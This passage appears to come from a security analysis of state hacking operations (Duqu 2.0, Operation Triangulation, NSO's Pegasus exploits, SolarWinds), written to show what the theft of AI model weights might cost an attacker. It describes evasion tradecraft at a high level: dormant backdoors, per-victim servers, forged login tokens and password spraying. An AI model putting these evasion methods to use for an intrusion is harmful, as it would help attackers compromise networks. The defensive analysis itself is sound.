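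### Why anyone would take the risk

Kaspersky was puzzled that an attacker would target it. In *The Mystery of Duqu 2.0*, it reasoned that attacking a top security firm almost guarantees exposure, so the attackers must either have been very confident or not have cared about being exposed. It concluded that they "probably took a huge bet" on staying hidden, and lost.

Overconfidence fits the evidence much better than indifference does. People who don't mind discovery have no reason to keep their malware off the disk, build a different version for each victim and erase a mailbox on the way out. Overconfidence also fits the model. In the die example, even a 6 did not justify using a very stealthy exploit from the reserve on a target certain to expose it. Someone who accepted Kaspersky's own estimate of the risk would have stayed away unless the prize was exceptional. The attackers presumably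 thought the risk was lower, and they did go undetected for several months.

The information the attackers sought was also unusual, because knowing how Kaspersky finds malware, and which operations it is investigating, would help them hide their other operations. It could make many of their other tools last longer, so they might have accepted even a fairly high chance of losing the few they used against Kaspersky. Model weights would not normally offer a similar benefit, but a model that is very good at finding software flaws could, because the thief might use it to replace the exploits lost in stealing it.

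### What Israel reportedly saw

In October 2017, American newspapers reported a much bigger gain. The New York Times wrote that Israeli officers inside Kaspersky's network had watched Russian government hackers use the company's antivirus software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes. Antivirus software suits this kind of search because it has to read every file on a computer and send suspicious ones back to its maker. The Israelis gave the NSA screenshots and other documentation.

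*Israel tipped off the NSA* (2017), a Washington Post story that appeared in the Los Angeles Times, gives a slightly different account. In it, the Israelis found NSA hacking tools on Kaspersky's network and warned the agency, whose investigators concluded that the Russian government had the tools. The investigators traced the leak to an employee of the NSA's elite hacking unit who had taken the material home and put it on a computer that ran Kaspersky's antivirus. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and neither newspaper published the evidence.

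Kaspersky confirmed part of this and denied the rest. Kaspersky Lab's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* says that its software collected an archive from a home computer in the Baltimore area because the archive contained malware from the Equation group, which the industry links to the NSA. The archive also contained four documents with classification markings and what appeared to be the malware's source code. An analyst told Eugene Kaspersky, who had the archive deleted. The company found no sign that the files had left its network, and no detection rule that searched for classification markings.

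Kaspersky did find a rule from 2015 that looked for words such as "secret". An analyst had written it to detect an unrelated piece of malware that searched for files with such names. Kaspersky suggested that somebody watching the analyst's screen might have misread the rule. The company also found that the owner of the home computer had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office with a backdoor, which would have given other people a way to reach the same files.

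Kaspersky had a great deal to lose, and its denial can't settle what the Israelis saw. Both sides agree that Kaspersky's software picked up NSA tools from a private computer. They disagree about whether Russian intelligence got the tools through Kaspersky, and whether anyone deliberately used the software to look for secrets. Russian intelligence may not have needed the company's help. The Washington Post mentions a possible flaw in the software and Russia's surveillance of internet providers as other routes, though Kaspersky said it encrypted customers' data.

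If the newspapers are right, Israel gained far more from the intrusion than it lost. It gave up one live kernel exploit, an ageing certificate and a platform that had already been in use for over a year. By their account, it discovered a source of American secrets that Russia was using, and earned the gratitude of the United States, its most important ally. Nearly two dozen American agencies had been Kaspersky customers. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 90 days to remove the software, and the New York Times says this decision rested largely on what Israel had learned. Israel had already passed on its findings, so detection of the intrusion could not undo the gain.

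That doesn't make the intrusion a good bet in advance. The intruders' searches suggest that they came to learn about Kaspersky's technology and investigations, and they may have found the Russian operation by luck. If Kaspersky's account is closer to the truth, the gain was only a warning that some NSA tools had leaked, which was still worth having. In either version, Kaspersky, the victim, suffered the most visible punishment. It earned $374 million of its $633 million in annual sales in the United States and Western Europe, where its reputation depended more on what the intruders said they saw than on who they were.

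### Operation Triangulation

The second intrusion, Operation Triangulation, targeted Kaspersky employees' iPhones rather than the company's computers. According to Paganini's *Operation Triangulation* (2023), it began in 2019 or earlier and was still running when Kaspersky announced it on 1 June 2023. It was a zero-click attack, meaning it took over a phone without any action by the owner.

Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), three of the Kaspersky researchers who worked on it, called it the most sophisticated attack chain they had ever seen. It used four zero-days and worked on versions of Apple's iOS up to 16.2:

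1. The phone received an iMessage with a malicious PDF and processed it without showing anything to the owner. A flaw in an undocumented font instruction, which dated from the early 1990s, let the attackers run their code.
2. A program of about 11,000 lines used a second flaw, in the kernel's handling of memory, to read and write all of the phone's physical memory.
3. Newer iPhones have a hardware protection that should stop even an attacker with that much access from taking full control. The program got around it through an undocumented feature of the chip.
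4. The attackers now controlled the phone, but they did not install their spyware yet. They deleted the traces of the break-in and opened an invisible window of the Safari browser, which loaded a web page that checked who the victim was.
5. If the phone passed the check, the page exploited a fourth flaw, in Safari. A different kernel exploit then used the second and third flaws again, and the attackers finally installed the implant.

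Steps 4 and 5 gave the attackers no new power over the phone. The attackers used an extra zero-day and a second kernel exploit as a precaution, presumably so that the implant would reach only the intended victims and a researcher who caught the message would not get the rest of the exploit chain. The Hacker News' *Operation Triangulation* (2023) likewise reports that the operators went to "great lengths" to cover their tracks while collecting data from the phones.

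To use the chip feature, the attackers wrote some data, its destination and a code calculated from the data into particular registers, which are small storage locations in the hardware. Larin and colleagues found no mention of the registers they didn't know in Apple's firmware or public source code. They also monitored a Mac with the same feature and never saw its software use them. In January 2024, the hardware hacker Hector Martin recognised the calculated code, which had looked like a secret hash, as an error-correcting code. That suggests the feature is a tool for testing the chip's cache, the fast memory close to the processor.

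How the attackers learned about the hardware feature is still unknown. They could have worked out the values in the code by trial and error, but only if they knew that the feature existed and which registers controlled it. Larin and colleagues left open whether the information had been disclosed by mistake. The exploit supported five generations of iPhone chip, from the A12 to the A16. Knowledge of the feature was probably the hardest thing to replace in either operation, since money alone might not be enough to obtain a similar secret.

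### How the phones gave it away

In early 2023, Kaspersky researchers noticed suspicious connections on the company's Wi-Fi from colleagues' iPhones and iPads. Once they saw a pattern, they collected the devices. Apple's restrictions, which make iPhones harder to attack, also prevent their owners from inspecting them, so the researchers made offline backups and searched those with a public forensic tool, as Kaspersky explained in its first announcement. The attackers had removed traces of the attack, but the times at which files and database entries had changed were enough to reconstruct the order of events.

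Understanding the exploits took much longer. The team noticed the traffic at the beginning of the year, went public in June and presented all four flaws on 27 December. Its analysis was still not quite finished, and it could not explain the chip feature. The work took nearly a year, even though the company had already found more than thirty zero-days in use by attackers. An AI lab's security team might see the same strange traffic, but would probably have to hand the phones to someone else to find out what caused it.

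Detection didn't burn the tools at once either, because the attackers kept working for months while Kaspersky investigated. Apple then patched a kernel flaw that Kaspersky had reported, according to Sophos, and blocked access to the registers in iOS 16.6. Kaspersky also released a free program that checks for the infection. Publishing such details can help criminals, though. Eugene Kaspersky had warned in 2015 that they would sooner or later copy the techniques of state attackers, and phones without the updates remained vulnerable.

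Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB, blamed the NSA and said the attackers had also reached diplomatic staff in Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* (2023). An accusation by one intelligence service against a rival is weak evidence by itself. The Hacker News still described the attacker as unknown in October 2023. The technical findings don't identify a country, but they suggest an attacker with a great deal of money and patience.

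### The two operations compared

| | Duqu 2.0 | Operation Triangulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tools lost | One unpatched Windows flaw, a stolen certificate, the spying platform | Four unpatched Apple flaws, including the way around the chip's protection, and the implant |
| Time before discovery | Months inside Kaspersky, about a year and a half for the campaign | About four years for the campaign |
| Known reach | Fewer than 100 victims | Dozens of iPhones, possibly thousands |
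| Intelligence taken | Kaspersky's research and, reportedly, evidence of Russian searches for American secrets | Data from the phones, including estimates of their location |
| Suspected sponsor | Israel, according to former American officials; Israel denied it | The NSA, according to the FSB |
| Known penalty for the sponsor | None | None |

Triangulation's operators lost more than Duqu 2.0's, but they had also had longer to use what they lost. The range in the table comes from Schneier on Security's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (2024), and is too wide for anyone outside the operation to tell what each phone was worth to the operators. The same four exploits may not have worked for all four years of the campaign. Operators of long campaigns normally have to replace parts of their exploit chains as vendors update their software, so the chain that Kaspersky caught may have been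 the latest of several.

The two attackers also seem to have made different kinds of decisions. The people behind Duqu 2.0 picked Kaspersky for what it knew and took a risk to get it. Sophos reports that Kaspersky was confident it was not Triangulation's main target. If so, the operators endangered everything they were collecting from diplomats and others to add one security company's staff to the list. Attacking one more phone took little extra effort, but a phone that connected to the wrong Wi-Fi network could expose the operation. This is the clearest example in either case of the danger of reuse.

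Whichever states were responsible, neither seems to have suffered for being suspected. Kaspersky could only make them lose tools and access, and that wasn't enough to keep either attacker out. It may have kept others out. In 2017 Kaspersky Lab said it had found no intrusion into its corporate network apart from Duqu 2.0, though it could have missed some.

Operation Triangulation changed where a defender has to look, because it infected employees' phones. An AI lab can log every connection to the servers that hold its weights, but it cannot inspect its engineers' phones. Kaspersky noticed the infected phones only because they were using the office Wi-Fi, and it would have missed the same traffic on a mobile network.

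## Zero-click spyware on the phones of high-value people

An intelligence service can learn a great deal from an engineer's phone about how to reach model weights, even though the weights aren't stored on it. The best-documented phone spyware is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) draws on internal NSO documents that came out in an American lawsuit. The documents show a dashboard that sorts a victim's calls, messages, emails, files and calendar, with a separate tab for credentials, probably saved passwords and login tokens. With those, a spy can keep reading the victim's online accounts after the spyware is gone from the phone. The spy can also set the microphone to record when the calendar shows an important meeting.

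All of this would help someone trying to steal an idea that fits in a sentence or two. It would also help someone looking for an insider, because a phone can reveal who has access to the weights and which of those people are unhappy or in debt.

If a target is too careful, NSO suggests in its training material a "close-circle infection", which means going after colleagues, friends or relatives instead. A lab can set rules for its employees' phones, but it can hardly do the same for their families' phones.

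### How a zero-click attack differs from phishing

A zero-click attack hides an exploit in a message or call that the phone processes automatically, so the victim doesn't have to do anything and sees nothing to distrust. In a phishing attack, the victim has to act, usually by opening a link to a page that attacks the browser. Employees can learn to distrust links, and the phishing message often stays on the phone as evidence.

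A Pegasus customer enters a phone number, and the system checks whether it belongs to a smartphone, which operating system the phone runs, whether it is switched on and which apps it has. The system then uses a zero-click exploit if it has one that fits, and otherwise helps the customer write a phishing message. Customers never choose the exploit. Yaron Shohat, NSO's chief executive, explained in a deposition published as Meta's *Designation List Report* (2025) that they "don't care which vector they use" as long as they get the intelligence.

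So the most valuable exploits are the default, rather than being saved for the most important targets. NSO does ration them a little. Amnesty International describes limits on how often a customer can attack the same person and how long it must wait between attempts, since even a failed attack can leave traces. NSO also sets up separate accounts and servers for each customer, so that exposing one doesn't expose the rest. But customers use the same exploits, so when one customer loses an exploit, the others lose it too.

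NSO doesn't let most customers use Pegasus against American phone numbers, which gives some protection to staff at American labs. This is a policy rather than a technical limit, and it doesn't restrain a state that has its own tools.

### The WhatsApp exploits

The lawsuit that produced these documents concerned a series of exploits that worked through WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app. NSO approved the first, Heaven, in January 2018. It was the company's first zero-click exploit for most Android phones. That December an NSO employee warned colleagues that changes to WhatsApp's servers were making every installation fail. Ramon Eshkar, an NSO executive, confirmed in his own deposition, also published as Meta's *Designation List Report* (2025), that the company's developers had restored the WhatsApp route at least once after such a change. Heaven's successor was called Eden.

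On 2 May 2019 an intern at WhatsApp noticed messages with suspicious data in fields that users can't edit. According to Courthouse News' *Israeli spyware program takes center stage in trial over WhatsApp hacks* (2025), engineers had a fix ready by 6 May but persuaded their managers to hold it back while they tried to capture the spyware. They failed, and released the fix on 13 May. Kaspersky had lost evidence by alerting the Duqu intruders too early. WhatsApp avoided that mistake, but its delay left NSO's customers with a working exploit for another week.

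NSO reacted quickly. In a message dated 12 May, Eshkar told colleagues that the exploit had stopped working and that staff were removing it from customers' systems, because further attempts would fail and leave traces. "These kind of capabilities comes and go," Eshkar wrote. NSO still had to work out the effect on expected sales and find the "next solution".

NSO's next solution was Erised. CyberScoop's *NSO Group used WhatsApp exploits after the messaging app sued* reports that NSO used it until at least May 2020, although WhatsApp had sued in October 2019. In June 2020, NSO asked the court to dismiss WhatsApp's request for an injunction. WhatsApp and Meta's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2025) quotes NSO's summary of what had happened since 13 May 2019: "Nothing." An attacker's claim that it has stopped is therefore very weak evidence that it has.

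Erised seems to have been worse than Heaven, which it replaced. Heaven worked on most Android phones, while Amnesty International thinks Erised worked only on Samsung phones.

### What the replacements cost

NSO admitted at trial that it spends tens of millions of dollars a year on ways to install its spyware through messaging apps, browsers and operating systems, according to Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025). Calcalist's *Inside NSO’s WhatsApp hack* cites a Meta document, based partly on NSO's data, showing that the WhatsApp exploits alone brought in $61.71 million between the second quarter of 2018 and the second quarter of 2020. The profit was either $21.31 million or $40.24 million, depending on how research and development is counted.

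The difference between those two figures suggests that, on the broader count, development cost at least $19 million. That is a little over $6 million each for Heaven, Eden and Erised, including repairs. The average is crude, and NSO says Meta took the information out of context. But the estimate comes from an attacker's own business, and it measures replacement cost better than an exploit's asking price does.

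NSO could afford this. The Jerusalem Post reported that one of its executives testified that the standard price for European governments was $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time, plus $1 million or $2 million for targets abroad. One new contract would roughly have paid for a new exploit. Revenue from the WhatsApp exploits still fell after Eden's exposure, from $31.06 million in 2019 to $11.21 million in the first half of 2020, a 28% lower rate. Contracts signed earlier may have hidden part of the damage.

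### FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS

NSO was going through the same cycle with iPhones. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has captured two of NSO's exploits.

In March 2021 Citizen Lab examined a Saudi activist's iPhone, found that Pegasus had infected it, and kept a backup. *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021) reports that a later look at the backup turned up 31 files the phone had received just before the infection. They were named as GIF images, but 27 were copies of one small Photoshop file and four were PDFs. The researchers recognised the files because they matched crashes on another hacked phone. They sent them to Apple on 7 September, and Apple patched the flaw six days later. By then the exploit had been in use for at least seven months, and Citizen Lab had held the evidence for much of that time.

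They attributed the attack to NSO from two traces the spyware left. It had deleted an entry from one table in a phone database but left related entries in another, an error they had seen only with Pegasus. It also used a process name, "setframed", that they had found in a 2020 attack on a journalist and deliberately not published, so NSO had no reason to change it. A lab that catches an intruder could also keep some details private so that it can recognise the same intruder later.

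Citizen Lab found the second exploit much faster, in late summer 2023, while checking the phone of someone who worked for a Washington-based civil society organisation. Its report *BLASTPASS* (2023) came out the following week, on the same day as Apple's update. The attackers had put malicious images in attachments for Apple's Wallet app, and the exploit worked on the latest version of iOS. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab told Reuters that the attacker had probably made a mistake during installation, according to IT Business. Without that mistake, the exploit might have gone undetected for much longer.

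The known exploits form a fairly continuous series:

| Exploit | Route | Known use | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven | WhatsApp on most Android phones | 2018 | Changes by WhatsApp |
| Eden | WhatsApp | Until May 2019 | WhatsApp's fix after the intern's discovery |
| Dragonfly | iMessage on iOS 12 | 2019 | An Apple update, probably by accident |
| Erised | WhatsApp, apparently only on Samsung phones | Until at least May 2020 | Further changes by WhatsApp |
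| KISMET | iMessage on iOS 13 | 2020 | Probably BlastDoor, a new Apple defence |
| FORCEDENTRY | iMessage on iOS 14 | February to September 2021, possibly earlier | Apple's patch after Citizen Lab's report |
| BLASTPASS | iMessage on iOS 16 | 2023 | Apple's patch after Citizen Lab's report |

BlastDoor is a useful test of whether hardening a phone makes attacks harder. It handles incoming iMessage content in a confined part of the system, which limits the harm a malicious file can do. Marczak and colleagues suspect that it ended KISMET and that NSO built FORCEDENTRY to get around it. SecurityWeek (2021) noted that FORCEDENTRY came to light eight months after BlastDoor appeared. But NSO was already using the exploit by February, so BlastDoor forced it to do expensive new work but delayed it by a few months at most.

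Dragonfly shows how an exploit can stop working even when nobody has caught it. Google researchers were studying iMessage for similar flaws, and the changes Apple made as a result probably broke the exploit by accident. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, such updates lower an exploit's persistence, so an attacker has less reason to save it for later.

### New sellers and new victims

By 2024 Shohat believed that NSO's competitors had similar zero-click exploits, which they had lacked in 2018 and 2019. Paragon certainly had one by 2025. That year CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, relayed Citizen Lab's finding that Paragon's Graphite spyware had infected the iPhones of the Italian journalist Ciro Pellegrino and another European journalist through iMessage. A customer that loses access because one seller's exploit has failed can now go to another seller.

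NSO was still active too. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) describes a zero-click infection through iMessage in December 2025 or January 2026. The activist had the phone checked after receiving a threat notification, which Apple sends to people it believes spyware customers have targeted. At least 14 people in Serbia had received one. These notifications address one of the main weaknesses of zero-click detection, that victims normally have no reason to check their phones.

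Citizen Lab believes iOS 18.4.1 and later versions block the exploit. Apple released 18.4.1 in April 2025, so the activist's phone was probably out of date, and the customer may have been using an exploit that no longer worked on updated phones. The case therefore can't show whether Apple's latest hardening has raised attackers' costs. Memory Integrity Enforcement, which makes the phone's hardware check for the memory errors many exploits rely on, arrived with the iPhone 17, which never ran iOS 18.

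### Possible attacks on people at AI companies

The closest thing to public evidence of zero-click attacks on AI staff comes from iVerify (2025), a phone security company. In late 2024 and early 2025, it saw unusual activity on iPhones belonging to people connected with political campaigns, media organisations, governments and AI companies in the United States and the European Union. The phones had a very rare crash in the process that handles iMessage, which iVerify traced to a flaw it named NICKNAME. iMessage users can change the name and picture that their contacts see, and a rapid series of these changes could make the recipient's phone use memory it had already released.

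iVerify believes that someone targeted six phones. Four had crashes that matched NICKNAME, and two showed clear signs of a successful break-in. One phone created and deleted large numbers of iMessage attachments within seconds of a crash, as if someone were cleaning up. A senior EU official whose phone had crashed in this way also received a threat notification from Apple. All six owners had been targets of the Chinese Communist Party or had done something likely to interest it. iVerify doesn't say whether any of them worked at an AI company.

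Apple strongly denied that anyone had used the iMessage flaw maliciously (Orr, 2025, *iMessage flaw may have allowed for zero-click targeted attacks*). It called the flaw "a conventional software bug" that it had found and fixed in iOS 18.3 (Bastille, 2025, *Possible Spyware Attack on High-Profile iPhone Users Underscores Growing Mobile Device Risk*).

The crashes made up 0.0001% of the crash logs from a sample of 50,000 iPhones, and iVerify saw them only on the phones of very valuable targets. This is suggestive, but ordinary bugs can be rare too. Nobody recovered an exploit or spyware. The notification is good evidence that someone targeted the official, but not that they used this flaw. iVerify says that its evidence isn't proof and that the link to China is circumstantial. If iVerify is right, Apple disabled part of a state's exploit chain while thinking it was fixing an ordinary bug.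 The evidence is at most a reason for labs to examine their employees' phones.

### Why a state with its own tools might be more careful

NSO's customers have little reason to protect the exploits they share. Suppose that twenty governments use the same exploit and each has a 5% chance of exposing it in a given year (both figures are invented). The exploit survives the year with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

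If one government stops using the exploit, the chance that it still works next year rises only to $0.95^{19} \approx 0.38$, because the other nineteen keep using it. That government therefore gains almost nothing by holding back. Even if it attacks a lab that is certain to expose the exploit, it gives up only a 38% chance of still having the exploit next year, and NSO will try to supply another.

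A state that is the only user of an exploit gets the full benefit of using it sparingly. It can also choose a few targets and avoid people who are likely to have their phones checked. This may partly explain why Operation Triangulation lasted about four years. A lab's watchfulness should therefore matter much more to an intelligence service with its own exploits than to a Pegasus customer.

Money and lawsuits should matter less to a top intelligence service than to NSO. NSO lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, and Shohat testified that it was "struggling to keep our heads above water", Calcalist reported. In October 2025 a judge ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp, which NSO called "catastrophic" in its appeal, according to *NSO seeks to overturn WhatsApp case* (Smalley, 2025). The order may not have stopped NSO. WhatsApp said in *Fighting Spyware* (2026) that it had since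 disrupted phishing attempts linked to NSO, and it asked the court to hold NSO in contempt. A top intelligence service doesn't need to attract customers or investors, and $6 million for a new exploit is a small sum next to the $1 billion that the strongest attackers RAND describes might spend on one operation. Losing an exploit would mainly delay the service until it found a replacement.

States can also buy spyware to avoid risking their own. SMEX (2025), a Lebanese digital rights group, cites a Carnegie Endowment finding that over a third of countries bought spyware or similar technology between 2011 and 2023. A state with both would probably try the commercial spyware on a lab's employees first. Updating phones promptly would stop some of these attacks. Citizen Lab believed that Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that restricts features attackers often exploit, would have blocked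 BLASTPASS.

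## The SolarWinds operation and its discovery at FireEye

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had a backdoor in the networks of up to 18,000 organisations and stole from fewer than 1% of them. Unlike NSO's customers, the SVR did not share its tool with other attackers, so it had good reason to use it sparingly. It still lost the backdoor, because one of the organisations it stole from was FireEye, an American security company that investigates break-ins.

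### The poisoned update

SolarWinds, based in Austin, Texas, makes Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor their networks. The SVR broke into the company and tampered with the build process, the automated steps that turn source code into a finished program, so reviewing Orion's source code would not have revealed the change. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and published it as a normal update, which customers installed because security experts recommend installing updates.

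Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, testified at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that the operators did a dry run in October 2019, inserting harmless code to check that it reached the finished product. They compiled the working backdoor, which FireEye named SUNBURST, at the end of February 2020, and customers began receiving it in late March, according to Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021). In June the operators removed their code from the build system. Microsoft thinks they may have had enough interesting targets by then. Stopping also made discovery less likely, since each new release gave someone at SolarWinds another chance to notice the change.

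Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the senators that the White House had counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies as victims. That is 0.6% of 18,000. The share robbed through Orion was probably even lower, because the Wall Street Journal had reported that the intruders broke into as many as 30% of the victims in other ways.

Suppose each organisation that the SVR robs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of tracing the theft back to Orion (an invented figure). With 100 victims, the backdoor stays secret with probability

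$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90,$$

but with 18,000 the probability is about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$. The real chances differed a great deal from one victim to the next, and FireEye's was surely far above one in a thousand.

### How the SVR protected its backdoor

The SVR also worked hard to lower the risk at each victim. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) lists many of its precautions:

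- The backdoor stayed inactive for 12 to 14 days after installation. An administrator who noticed its first connection would have little reason to suspect an update from two weeks earlier.
- It checked for security and analysis tools. If it found certain programs running, it stopped and tried again later, and it disabled some security services.
- Its traffic looked like Orion's normal communication with SolarWinds.
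- The operators often set up separate servers for each victim. They mostly used addresses in the victim's own country, and gave their servers names copied from the victim's network.
- Once they had working logins, they deleted their backdoors and came in the same way as employees.

Using servers in the United States also helped the attackers, because the NSA is not allowed to monitor domestic networks. Smith thought the attackers knew this.

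The operators installed Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing program that attackers often misuse, on the computers that interested them most. Security products look for it, so installing it risked detection. Microsoft concluded that the attackers considered the Orion backdoor "too valuable to lose" and hid its connection with Cobalt Strike, so that a defender who caught Cobalt Strike would see nothing that pointed to Orion. The backdoor changed a Windows setting so that the next routine launch of an unrelated program would run a small script. The script started Cobalt Strike and then undid the change.

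In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the SVR raised the stealth of its best tool by risking an expendable one instead. It customised even the expendable tool for each machine. Microsoft found no two copies that used the same control domain, and described this as an effort "normally not seen with other adversaries".

Mandia gave the senators another example of this restraint. Many intruders steal an administrator account that opens everything, like a hotel's master key. This group stole separate accounts for separate systems, like getting the key to room 404 and then the key to room 407. That took more work, but each login would have looked more ordinary.

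### From a second phone to the update

In late November 2020, FireEye's security staff investigated an alert that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account to receive the codes the company requires at login. Mandia (2021) told the House of Representatives in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* that such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out. But the employee had not registered the second phone, so somebody else was using the account.

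FireEye put more than 100 people on the investigation. They compared the evidence with 17 years of earlier cases and found no match. They also asked Microsoft and American intelligence agencies about the internet addresses the intruders had used, and nobody had seen them before. Because the intruders had used separate servers, FireEye could learn nothing from other victims. It announced the break-in on 8 December without knowing how the intruders had got in.

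The earliest trace of the attackers was on a server that ran Orion. After the other leads ran out, FireEye took apart the Orion update, which contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable. The investigators worked through more than a million lines of assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. They found the backdoor, told SolarWinds on 12 December, and the next day published ways to detect it.

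The first alert required no special skill, and an AI lab could easily have the same one. After such an alert, many companies would have reset the account, removed the second phone and perhaps never found the backdoor. The SVR would have lost one victim and kept the others. Mandia told the Senate Intelligence Committee that officials were not surprised by what FireEye had found. They had noticed suspicious behaviour on some networks but could not find the cause.

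FireEye also disclosed the break-in publicly, though its lawyers had advised that it had no legal duty to do so at that point. Microsoft, by contrast, had contracts that prevented it from telling one federal agency that another was a victim, so it had to ask each agency to pass on the news. A lab that finds a state's backdoor and keeps quiet protects itself, but it spares the attacker most of the loss that disclosure would cause.

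The intruders had been inside FireEye for several months, though Mandia said they might be active for three hours one day and then not return for a week. That schedule works for reading email, but it would be far too slow for stealing model weights from a lab that limits outgoing data. At the 200 kilobytes a second used earlier as an illustration, a three-hour session would copy about 2.2 gigabytes, so a two-terabyte file would take more than 900 sessions, or nearly 18 years at one a week. The thief would have to stay connected for much longer at a time, giving up one of the habits that made this group so hard to find.

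### What the SVR took from FireEye

The intruders searched for particular people and keywords, mainly related to FireEye's government work. They also stole tools from its red team, the staff customers hire to attack their systems as a real intruder would.

FireEye responded by making the stolen tools easier to detect (FireEye, 2020). Along with its announcement on 8 December, it published hundreds of countermeasures, mostly rules that security products could use to recognise the tools. It also listed known flaws that organisations should patch. It added the rules to its own products and shared them with the Department of Homeland Security. Anyone who used the stolen tools against a well-monitored network now risked being detected.

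The stolen tools were of fairly little use to begin with. None contained a zero-day, and many were already public. In *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, noted no reports of anyone misusing them. More than two months later, Mandia still had no evidence that any attacker had used them. That may be because of the countermeasures, or because the SVR had better tools of its own. FireEye did not think the theft would greatly improve the attackers' capabilities.

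An AI lab couldn't do the same after losing its weights. Hacking tools have to work on other people's computers, where defenders can look for them. A thief runs a stolen model on its own computers, where no detection rule or patch will stop it from working.

### What it lost elsewhere

The SVR lost much more than its access to FireEye when FireEye discovered the operation. SolarWinds removed the backdoor from Orion, and security companies began detecting it. The backdoor had a kill switch that stopped it permanently if its control domain led to certain internet addresses. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy used it to disable copies that were still running.

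But the kill switch did not remove intruders who had already moved further into a network. Where they had replaced the backdoor with stolen logins, losing it would not have locked them out. Each victim had to find them separately, and the precautions that had hidden them also made them harder to remove. Senator Marco Rubio noted that there was no template for removing them, because they had used different servers and methods for each victim.

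The SVR's most certain loss was therefore its access to thousands of organisations it had not yet robbed. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, told the senators that such access is valuable because a spy agency ordered to go after a new target can check whether it already has a way in. The SVR lost this access only after it had used the backdoor for about nine months on the targets it wanted most.

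### What defenders learned

Investigators identified several previously unknown pieces of malware. SolarWinds found SUNSPOT, which had inserted the backdoor during the build process. FireEye found TEARDROP, which loaded Cobalt Strike, and Symantec found a second loader, Raindrop. CISA's *Russian SVR Activities Related to SolarWinds Compromise* also lists GoldMax, GoldFinder and possibly Sibot as malware the SVR used.

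They also saw how the SVR forged login tokens. In many companies, a central server checks an employee's password and second factor, then signs a digital token that other services accept as proof of identity. Microsoft (2020) explained that an intruder who steals the certificate for signing these tokens can make one for any user, including the most privileged, without a password or second factor. Researchers had already described the technique in 2017. Smith told the senators that the intruders used it in only 15% of the cases Microsoft investigated, and only after they already had high privileges.

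Some of the SVR's precautions gave defenders a way to find it. The backdoor put a coded version of the infected network's name into the web addresses it looked up, so that its operators could choose their victims. FireEye worked out how to reverse the code, so a record of those lookups could serve as a list of organisations with the backdoor. The operators also named their servers after the victim's computers. Those names appeared in certificates that anyone scanning the internet could see, so a company could search for its own computer names at addresses it didn't own.

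Microsoft's engineers estimated from the amount of work in each intrusion that at least 1,000 skilled people had taken part. If this rough guess is right, the operation was about as large as those expected from the strongest class of attacker that RAND's top security level is supposed to stop.

Even so, at least one simple defence worked. The Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the backdoor could not contact its operators. SolarWinds's chief executive confirmed that Orion works without one. Mandia was less impressed by firewalls in general, because a firewall had never stopped any of the more than 600 test attacks his company carried out each year. A firewall has to let some traffic through, and a skilled attacker can imitate that traffic, as the SVR did, whereas a disconnected server has no such traffic to imitate.

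### What the SVR did next

The American government formally blamed the SVR in April 2021, according to an update to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020). A month later, British and American agencies described the service's recent methods in NCSC's *Further TTPs associated with SVR cyber actors* (2021). The SVR was using several publicly available exploits and Sliver, a free tool for controlling hacked computers, so it had little to lose if these were exposed.

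It is less clear that the loss of the Orion backdoor caused the change. CISA thought the SVR had adopted some methods in response to earlier government advisories. But the clearest statement of this, which The Washington Times (2021) quotes from the May advisory, concerns a report from July 2020, when the SolarWinds operation was still secret. The SVR evidently changes its tools after exposure, but it had also been using simple methods all along. Within a week of FireEye's discovery, CISA (2020) had evidence that the intruders had other ways in. Mandia testified that the most common one was password spraying, in which an attacker tries likely passwords on many accounts.

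The same group, which Dutch intelligence had penetrated years earlier, kept attacking technology companies. In May 2023 it broke into Hewlett Packard Enterprise's cloud email, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Shares New Guidance in Wake of 'Midnight Blizzard' Cyberattack*. In late November it got into Microsoft by guessing a password.

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains how the attackers got in. They tried only a few passwords on a limited number of accounts, and routed the attempts through home internet connections to avoid attention. One password opened an old test account that did not require a second login factor. From there they took over an old test application with high privileges in Microsoft's corporate systems, and used it to give their own applications access to employees' mailboxes. Microsoft (2024) reported that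 they read emails belonging to senior leaders and to security and legal staff. They were initially looking for what Microsoft knew about them, much as the Duqu 2.0 intruders had wanted to know what Kaspersky was investigating.

Microsoft discovered the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. Lists of suspicious internet addresses were of little use because the attackers changed theirs so often. Microsoft found the attackers by combining its mailbox logs with its "extensive knowledge" of the group. Some of that knowledge presumably came from the SolarWinds investigation, though Microsoft did not say how much. Microsoft also discovered that the group was targeting other organisations, and warned them.

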